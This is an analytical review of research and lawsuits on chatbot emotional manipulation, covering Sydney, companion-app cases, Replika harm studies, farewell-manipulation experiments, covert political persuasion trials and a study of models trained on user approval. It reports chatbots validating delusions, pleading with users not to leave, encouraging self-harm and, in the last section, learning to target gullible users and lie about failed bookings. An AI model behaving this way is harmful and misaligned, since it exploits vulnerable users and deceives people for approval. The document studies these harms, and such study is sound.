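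Later chatbots did not always act like jealous lovers, as Sydney did when it begged Roose, "Please don't leave me." Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who died in 2025 and whose mother is suing OpenAI, told ChatGPT that he wanted his former girlfriend back, though it was probably a bad idea. In the log that 404 Media published, ChatGPT agreed that it was a bad idea for now, told him he was not a bad person for wishing otherwise, and promised that he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do". Such a promise puts no pressure on anyone, and most people would find it kind, but it may keep a lonely person coming back for much longer than begging would.

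Roose also didn't want Sydney's affection, whereas Setzer came home and went straight to his room to talk to Dany. Setzer and Pierre were using apps designed for this sort of relationship. Gavalas wasn't, and accounts differ on how his relationship with Gemini began. The Journal reported that he named the chatbot Xia, but according to AI Law Wiki's summary of the complaint, Gemini called itself Xia after he upgraded to a newer model.

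People generally sought these chatbots out, but a suit filed in November 2026 is a partial exception. The plaintiff in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) is a 13-year-old girl who, according to her lawyers, "never sought out Gemini". It appeared in Google search on her school laptop, and within about three months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The lawyers allege that it diagnosed her with severe disorders and coached her to hide her distress from her family. They are suing partly under a new California law on companion chatbots. Olson had worried about this kind of case when Microsoft put a chatbot in its search engine.

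Sydney quarrelled with users about the date, their manners and their marriages, whereas the later complaints are mostly about sycophancy. According to PPC Land, Florida's lawyers cite a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that one of its models had become too supportive. Users have more reason to return to a chatbot that affirms their delusions than to one that calls them delusional.

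Gemini seems to have done both with Gavalas. It went along with him for weeks, but when he asked whether it was all a game, it allegedly treated his doubt as the symptom. Sydney had done something similar to Hutchins, a security researcher it called "confused or delusional" when he was right about what year it was. Hutchins was testing a search engine and had no reason to believe it, while Gavalas, by the end, had his own reasons to want the story to be true.

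Roose talked to Sydney for two hours, whereas Pierre talked to Eliza for six weeks and Gavalas to Gemini for about two months. Microsoft blamed long sessions for Bing's behaviour and limited them to five turns. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but no company could sell a companion chatbot with a five-turn limit. Google has said that speaking to Gemini leads people to have longer conversations than typing does.

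Of the critics of 2023, Sacasas came closest to predicting these cases. He feared that chatbots would reinforce a fragile person's darkest thoughts. Critics who based their idea of a manipulative chatbot on Sydney's transcripts would have looked for the wrong signs. Gleiser feared that people would believe the machine was real, which fits the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired retiree from New Jersey. A Meta chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address, and he had a fatal fall on his way there. Gleiser's fear fits Gavalas's case less well, since Gemini's reminders that it was a language model did not end the relationship. None of these cases supports Klein's forecast that chatbots would manipulate people on behalf of advertisers.

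### What case reports can't show

Lawsuits are a bad way to find out how often chatbots harm people. Character.AI had more than 20 million users when Turkle and Pataranutaporn wrote, and more than a billion people now use AI. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots influenced none of them. Many of those people would have confided in a chatbot, and some would have left distressing chat logs.

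We should therefore expect the list of deaths to grow as chatbots spread, whether they are harmful, harmless or on balance helpful. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide don't appear in court filings. OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of distress in their conversations. The Decoder cites this data to say that more than two million people a week have mental-health problems "related to ChatGPT use", but many of them may have come to ChatGPT because they were already distressed.

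The cases also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Claire is sure that Pierre would have lived, and she knew him far better than any outside expert, but she can't know how those six weeks would have gone without Eliza. He might have talked to Claire or a doctor instead, or brooded alone.

Logs are better at establishing the causes of particular acts. Gavalas would hardly have gone looking for a humanoid robot at a storage facility near Miami's airport if Gemini hadn't told him there was one. If his messages about the trip were true, the chatbot caused it in the ordinary sense of the word. His death is harder to explain, because people in failing marriages sometimes kill themselves without being told any such story. But according to the suit, the chatbot argued for his death over his objections, which would be much stronger evidence of influence than his use of Gemini alone.

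Even a complete record wouldn't yield a percentage of blame. If Gavalas would have lived had his marriage been happy, and would also have lived had he never used Gemini, then the unhappy marriage and the chatbot were both necessary for his death, and it makes no sense to assign 60% of the blame to one and 40% to the other. Similarly, the defence that a user was already in crisis may be true, and may even show that the crisis was necessary for the death, but it doesn't show that the chatbot wasn't. Companies know that some of their users are in crisis, so it is more useful to ask whether the product made things worse for such people than a reasonable alternative would have.

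Finally, all of this evidence is selective. Lawyers take the cases with the worst logs and quote the worst pages, and the lawyer in the Gavalas case, Jay Edelson, has several suits against AI companies. The companies hold the full records and also choose what to mention, such as how many times a chatbot recommended a hotline. "Many times" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the conversation ran to 50 pages or 2,000.

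### The charge of moral panic

A sceptic can conclude from these limits that the alarm is a moral panic, the kind of grossly disproportionate public fear that new media tend to provoke. A reader of Marcus's essay on Pierre cited the classic precedent, Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which allegedly set off a wave of suicides after it appeared in 1774. The reader asked what the chatbot had done wrong that Goethe hadn't. An open letter that Marcus recommended had warned that people can't help responding to chatbots, but the same is true of King Lear and Batman.

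The reader who asked this agreed with Marcus about the dangers and thought chatbots needed better safeguards, but the question is still a good one. Reporters and prosecutors have both tended to choose the most lurid cases, and the states that sued OpenAI had just seen Meta agree to a settlement worth up to $18 billion over harm to children. Roose also made both Sydney and Setzer famous, so the two cases are not quite independent signs of a trend, although Setzer's journal and his mother's lawsuit would exist without Roose.

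Marcus had already partly answered people who said that suicides have always had many triggers. He thought the scale of chatbot use mattered, and so did the intimacy that people develop with chatbots. Bestsellers also reach many people, so intimacy distinguishes chatbots from books better than scale does. *Werther* has the same words for every reader and can't reply, so a reader has to connect the book to his own life himself. But Eliza replied to what Pierre had just written, and Gemini, if the transcripts are accurate, told one man that his own father couldn't be trusted.

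The charge of panic is therefore fair against anyone who infers an epidemic from a dozen lawsuits. The charge is much less persuasive about the individual cases, where the logs contain conduct that nobody would excuse in a human friend or therapist. A therapist who encouraged a patient's delusions for two months couldn't defend himself by saying that most of his other patients were fine, or that some people had once taken a novel too seriously.

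## Observation of companion chatbots in ordinary use

The lawsuits describe a few dozen of the more than one billion people who use AI. To find out how often chatbots behave as Sydney did, researchers need ordinary conversations, but these are private and mostly stored on companies' servers. One team instead studied what Replika users had chosen to share publicly.

### Screenshots from Replika users

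Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, downloaded six years of public posts, ending on 14 March 2023, from the largest Replika forum on Reddit. Many of the posts contained screenshots of chats. They used software to read the text in the images and to separate the speakers by position, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. This gave them 35,390 excerpts, typically a few exchanges long, from 10,149 users.

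Two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand, together with the posts around them, and settled on 13 kinds of harmful behaviour as they went. They then gave the definitions and some examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which coded the rest. In all, 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour. The human coders found it in 23% of their random sample, so GPT-4o probably labelled slightly too many excerpts as harmful.

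The researchers sorted the harmful excerpts into six categories:

| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example of Replika's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continued sexual advances after the user had refused |
| Relational transgression (breaking the rules people expect in a relationship) | 25.9% | Told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it |
| False information | 18.7% | Called the French Open a golf tournament |
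| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Called a user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Responded to a suicide plan with encouragement |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claimed to have used a hidden camera in someone's house |

Manipulation is a small part of relational transgression. The researchers found it in 365 excerpts, or 3.5% of the harmful ones and about 1% of the total. The label covered gaslighting, deception, emotional blackmail and pressure to buy things in the app. Replika sometimes acted jealous when users talked about their human relationships, and the researchers counted this as emotional blackmail. But they coded clinging remarks, such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me", as control, a separate category with 639 excerpts, because they considered control open and manipulation subtle.

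This definition is close to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, and it would class much of what Sydney said to Roose as control rather than manipulation. The 1% figure for manipulation is therefore too narrow a measure of Sydney-like conduct. Sydney also clung to people and insulted them, and adding control and verbal abuse raises the share to just under 5% of all excerpts.

Some of the manipulation was commercial. In one exchange, a user had changed Replika's outfit but couldn't afford a necklace. Replika asked for one anyway, and the user promised to try to make it work. Klein had preferred chatbots funded by user fees to ones funded by advertisers, but Replika sold subscriptions and, according to Zhang and colleagues, still often pushed users to spend more.

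Only the last five weeks of the period came after Bing's launch, so some of this conduct almost certainly predates Sydney's. The age of the posts is also a weakness, because Replika then ran on much less capable models than chatbots do now.

These percentages describe posted excerpts, not Replika conversations in general. Replika had more than 10 million users, and roughly one in a thousand contributed an excerpt. People post screenshots because the chat was funny, touching or alarming, and some had provoked the alarming ones. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do with it. If, for illustration, users posted half of their manipulative conversations and one in a thousand of the rest, the 1% among posted excerpts would correspond to about one conversation in 50,000.

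The study could also undercount manipulation. Users don't post screenshots of manipulation they haven't noticed, and those who gave in to a guilt trip may not want to describe it on Reddit. The study is good evidence that Replika did these things and that they upset people, but not of how often this happened.

### Rates across whole platforms

Companies can sample from all the conversations on their own products. To protect privacy, they have language models classify the conversations instead of having people read them. Companies have an interest in publishing low numbers, but few outsiders could do this research.

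In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They looked for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". They expected to find most of these cues among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, so they tracked people who had been among its top 1,000 users on at least one day. About 6,000 of these people spoke mostly English to ChatGPT.

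Even in this group, most people showed most of the cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The cues came up regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. In the researchers' survey of 4,076 users, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and those who did had more emotional conversations with it. Over three months most people's habits barely changed, though some became more emotional with ChatGPT and others less. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused these changes.

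An emotional cue is not manipulation, and being called "honey" may be harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a narrower estimate, that around 0.15% of weekly users show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time. Even 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people a week who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT.

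Some of the 1.2 million flagged users may not be victims, since attachment can be harmless and can arise without manipulation. False alarms are also a serious problem when detecting anything so rare, as OpenAI points out. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million flags would be false. But even if only one flag in ten were correct, that would still be 120,000 people, far more than have appeared in any court filing.

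Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that includes two Anthropic researchers, came closer to measuring influence. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, as none, mild, moderate or severe.

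The most common severe problem the researchers found was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% they found signs that a distortion had happened, such as the user adopting a false belief or acting on one. They think the second figure is an underestimate, because a user who realises the mistake later may never tell the chatbot.

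The risk of disempowerment depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for it, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of use. The risk also rose with the user's vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

These figures are rougher than they look. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But on a four-level scale, a "moderate" rating then counts as a match for "severe", so this agreement is weak evidence that the rate for severe cases alone is accurate. Neither this study nor OpenAI's estimates measured how often a chatbot pleaded, sulked or made threats, so we have no good rate for conduct like Sydney's on the big general-purpose chatbots.

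### Agreement more than pressure

Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it did so most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright invention. For instance, users would suggest that relatives or government agencies were stalking them and ask whether they were crazy. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users returned with bigger conspiracy theories. In most such conversations, the distortion grew over time and the users actively sought validation.

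Among conversations with Claude that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it. Microsoft had cited thumbs-up ratings in Sydney's favour, but these ratings don't reflect harms that users haven't noticed.

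The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them reached through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label every message. The model agreed with the majority of human raters about 78% of the time.

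The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. Love also came up often, although the paper reports in one passage that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and in another that 15 did. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. This is a little like Roose's conversation, in which he told the chatbot he liked it before it said it loved him, but these users, unlike Roose, wanted the subject to continue.

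Moore and colleagues found that after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations lasted more than twice as long, on average, as they did after other messages. Declarations of love may keep people talking, which would give a company that wants engagement a reason to let its chatbot make them. Or people who would talk for hours anyway may be more likely to exchange romantic messages. The researchers say their data fit both explanations.

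The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged these thoughts or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. That 10% is only about seven messages, which is too few to give a precise failure rate, though still a lot for a failure this serious.

The paper's figure for sycophancy, more than 70% of chatbot messages, is harder to interpret. One of the behaviours it counts is restating what the user has just said, which therapists do deliberately and which was most of what ELIZA could do. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the fact that all 19 users had delusions reflects how they chose the sample. Only four participants gave their age and sex, too few to show who is most at risk.

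*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how newer chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had been through delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. The test is hard because each history already contains an older chatbot's replies, but a user deep in a delusion presents a chatbot with the same kind of history.

### What people say they get from chatbots

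Many people who confide in chatbots say it helps, and most are not in a delusional spiral. *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025) describes the pair's research at the institute Data & Society, based on interviews, diaries and focus groups with people who turn to chatbots for companionship or emotional support. When asked what time of day they did this, participants repeatedly answered, "When I'm alone."

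Participants used the chatbot at times such as during a sleepless night, after a work meeting or before a date. Some wanted company, while others wanted a break from other people. They were relieved not to have to worry about being judged, being misunderstood or burdening someone, and one said it was "easier to talk to a robot". Some would have preferred a friend or a therapist but didn't feel they could get one. One participant, who had lived abroad, blamed their growing use of ChatGPT on the isolation of American life.

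Other research has found similar benefits, usually with some unease. A user quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) valued having something that "listens without judgment, even if it's not real", while another urged people to "Go out and meet real people". *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which users of AI companions said they felt validated and could rehearse social situations, but also expressed more distress of several kinds.

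The Data & Society participants often began by saying that they knew the chatbot wasn't real, so they would have learned nothing new from the reminders that Véliz recommended. Their statements fit Sacasas's account of the danger better than Gleiser's fear that people would be fooled. Gleiser's fear fits the users in the delusion logs much better, since all of them treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

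People also liked being in control of the conversation. Garofalo and Vecchione compare the chatbot to a talking mirror, which reflects the tone and limits the user sets. Sydney, by contrast, argued with people and wouldn't drop a subject when Roose asked. Most of these participants would probably have ended the conversation. The researchers see a different danger, that people end up listening to an echo of themselves. The essay can't show how common the benefits are, because it doesn't give the number of participants, and people who agree to keep a diary about their chatbot may be more reflective than most.

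### Loneliness as cause or effect

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and that those who did reported lower well-being. The link with lower well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed more about themselves. But heavy use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose seems to matter more than the time spent. The study also found no evidence that a chatbot companion made up for having few friends.

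A single survey can't show what came first, so *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later, when 439 replied. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to use them more for companionship. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company.

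The effects were very small. A user whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being through continued use. On an IQ test, that difference would be less than half a point. A few people may have done much worse than the average, and some of them may be among the 743 who never answered the second survey.

The order of events also remains uncertain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accounted for well-being at the start, but they measured time with other people only at the second survey, along with chatbot use and later well-being. The same results could arise if someone moved to a new city halfway through the year, lost touch with friends, became unhappy and then turned to a chatbot for company. To separate these explanations, researchers have to decide at random who uses what, as OpenAI and MIT did in a trial alongside their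 study of ChatGPT.

It is fairly well established that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, that lonely people are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that conversations with vulnerable users carry more risk, but not that chatbots made these people lonely or ill. The concentration also doesn't prove that everyone else is resistant to manipulation. Most ChatGPT users may be hard to manipulate, or they may never have talked to it about anything that matters to them. Researchers can't learn from logs how contented people would respond to a month of jealousy from a chatbot, because few of them would keep talking to it for that long.

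## Experiments on emotional manipulation by chatbots

Researchers have recently run randomised experiments to test whether a chatbot can keep people talking, change their decisions and political views, and make them attached to it.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied what happens when users try to leave companion apps. They found that 11% to 20% of users say goodbye before leaving, and that on some apps more than half do after a long conversation, according to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, so a company that makes money from engagement has a reason to want the app's reply to delay them.

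The team first audited six real companion apps. GPT-4o, rather than a real person, played the user. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and classified them by hand.

Five of the apps responded to some farewells with emotional manipulation: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average is 37% for these five apps and 31% with the sixth included. Another version of the paper gives 43% instead of 37%, but the counts for the five apps add up to 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000.

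The sixth app, Flourish, used none of the tactics, as the researchers had predicted. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose). Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave. It is weaker evidence that the profit motive explains the other five apps' behavior, because all five earn money from engagement, yet their rates ranged from 13.5% to 59%. Some of that difference may come from the characters. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend will object when the user logs off.

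To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The participants then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye |
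|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
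| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

All five lines kept people in the chat longer. The paper's best-known figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, counts the messages people sent after "one more thing". People who got the polite farewell hardly ever wrote back, so even three or four short messages were a large multiple. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. Part of the effect is ordinary conversation, because "one more thing" invites a reply in a way that "take care" doesn't.

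The participants then rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why "one more thing" worked. Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with longer stays, which suggests that annoyed people retorted quickly and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. These findings are less certain than the engagement figures, because the researchers randomised what Jessie said but not what people felt, and asked about feelings only after the chat ended.

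Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The polite replies came from people who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and they are good support for Robertson's argument that people are gentle with anything that seems to have feelings.

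In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. De Freitas concluded in his interview with Harvard that "no one should feel like they're immune to this." That goes a little beyond the data, because some people must have ignored the pleading reply, which drew fewer than one message per person on average.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, their answers averaged 74 for restraint and 70 for the needy plea, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell and 43 for "One more thing". Readers rated "One more thing" as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they didn't hold it against the company. The tactic that was most effective at keeping people in the chat was therefore also one of the least likely to make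 them stop using the app. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a more recent summary of the research, adds that curiosity keeps people in the chat less when they see the reply as an attempt to manipulate them.

Sydney's "Please don't leave me" is almost word for word the same as the needy plea, which kept people for the shortest time of the five tactics and was among the most resented. Its offer to tell Roose a secret was much closer to the "one more thing" tactic, and he asked to hear the secret.

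These experiments support Véliz and Edwards's objection to machines that fake feelings. A simulated emotion can get people to do something they had just said they wouldn't do and don't enjoy. But it only kept them in a chat for another minute or so, which is not an injury, and nobody in the study became lonelier or bought anything.

### Guilt and fear in decisions

Véliz's own example was an AI that shames someone into an expensive purchase. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing that in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented food supplements.

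The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to push one side. For some participants, they also told it to use tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. For others, they told it not to deceive anyone but did not specify a method. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could back it with part of their bonus payment.

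In the policy discussions, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of the model's responses that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it didn't make the model noticeably more convincing. With or without the instruction, the model changed more minds than the cards did, by similar amounts. In the other two subjects, the tactics helped on some measures. For instance, when the model used them, more people switched supplements, and more became surer of a fund they already leaned towards. The investment task was the only one in which the model got people to risk their own money significantly more often than the cards did.

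On this evidence, guilt and fear sometimes make a one-sided argument more persuasive but often add nothing. This modestly supports the concern that emotional tactics distort decisions. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the number of manipulative messages did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds, so counting such messages, as researchers did with the Replika excerpts, may not show how much they influenced people.

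*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion from a trial in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with a chatbot's help. Those with a manipulative chatbot moved towards harmful options significantly more often than those with a neutral one. But a chatbot that pushes a bad option by any means will probably sway more people towards it than one that pushes nothing, so this comparison can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of taking sides. The two versions of Gemini were meant to separate these effects.

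### Eight weeks of covert argument

Klein feared a chatbot that would know its users well and quietly influence them on someone else's behalf. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a similar chatbot for political persuasion. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and they recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot. After four weeks, when participants had got used to the new chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

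For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when this fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

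Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by about 1 point after the covert campaign, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to make its argument about basic income. By the fifth week only a third of the group had heard any of it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even with these changes, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never came across the subject.

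But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. The people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose conversations offered the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

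The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations shrank to 0.10 within three weeks. But timing doesn't explain the gap, because even among people who'd had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was only about 0.10, less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

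This is strong evidence against the idea that a company could easily shift its users' politics by slipping arguments into their chats. It is weaker evidence about advertising, which was Klein's main concern. The chats in the study seldom offered an opening to bring up basic income, but someone who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy has already raised the subject and may not have a firm opinion to overcome. The study also tested arguments, whereas the chatbot Klein imagined could have used whatever worked, including flattery.

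The 21 points support Klein's assumption that conversation persuades far better than a banner advertisement. But if manipulation means hidden influence, only the covert campaign qualifies, and it had very little effect.

### A month with a chatbot

These experiments provide little evidence about loneliness, the main concern of Sacasas and Gleiser. To study it, researchers have to follow people for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that OpenAI and MIT ran alongside their study of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a warmer, more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

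People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than those who talked less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This is the trial's most quoted finding, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may talk to ChatGPT more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

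The randomised comparisons are better evidence. At a given amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, which doesn't fit the fear that warmer, more humanlike design makes people dependent. But they also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. If a warm voice harms people by getting them to talk for longer, comparing people with equal use hides that harm. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice faded among heavy users.

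A newer and larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), looked directly at chatbots that seek a relationship. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it, to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and confided in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

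At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, attachment grew. People with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting without liking, a pattern known from addiction. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects. People found the warmest version off-putting, perhaps because it was too intense, as Sydney was.

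The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They call this a sign of "dependency formation". That is a strong label, because they measured wanting by how sad people felt when their conversations ended, and feeling a little sad at the end of a month of daily conversations is fairly normal. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the participants were about to lose the chatbot.

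The chatbot's warmth had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who had discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, but they were no worse off than those who had talked to the chatbot only once. The difference seems to have arisen because the people who discussed politics improved.

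The study supports Sacasas on attachment. A company can increase attachment by strengthening one feature of a chatbot, and users seem to get no lasting benefit. The study also gives some support to Gleiser, because a month with a warm version made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious, although most still didn't. It does not support the claim that such a chatbot makes ordinary adults lonely within a month.

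### How training for approval can produce manipulation

Nobody outside the companies can check whether training rewarded Sydney for influencing people, but researchers can train their own models and see what they learn. Micah Carroll helped lead an early attempt, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeated a simple cycle:

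1. A simulated user, played by another language model, brings the chatbot a problem.
2. The chatbot replies, and the simulated user gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
4. The updated chatbot goes back to the users for another round.

In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. When every user was gullible or overdependent and approved of replies that encouraged them, the chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds. The researchers then made only 2% of the users like this, and the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them while still giving the rest sensible advice.

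The chatbot could learn to treat gullible users differently without any intent to harm them. If gullible users reward encouragement and everyone else rewards good advice, a chatbot gets the most approval by giving each group what it likes. Training will therefore favour using any clue in the text that helps tell the groups apart. The chatbot treated the groups differently even when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible.

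Two safeguards were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced harmful replies to gullible users, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model screen out bad conversations helped more, but it backfired in one case. A chatbot that had learned to lie about failed ticket bookings, telling users they had succeeded, learned instead to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behavior, because the chatbot behaved well with nearly everyone.

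This demonstration used simulated users, some of whom the researchers designed to be gullible. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Williams and colleagues conceded that they had not tested real users, but argued that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people reward harmful replies.

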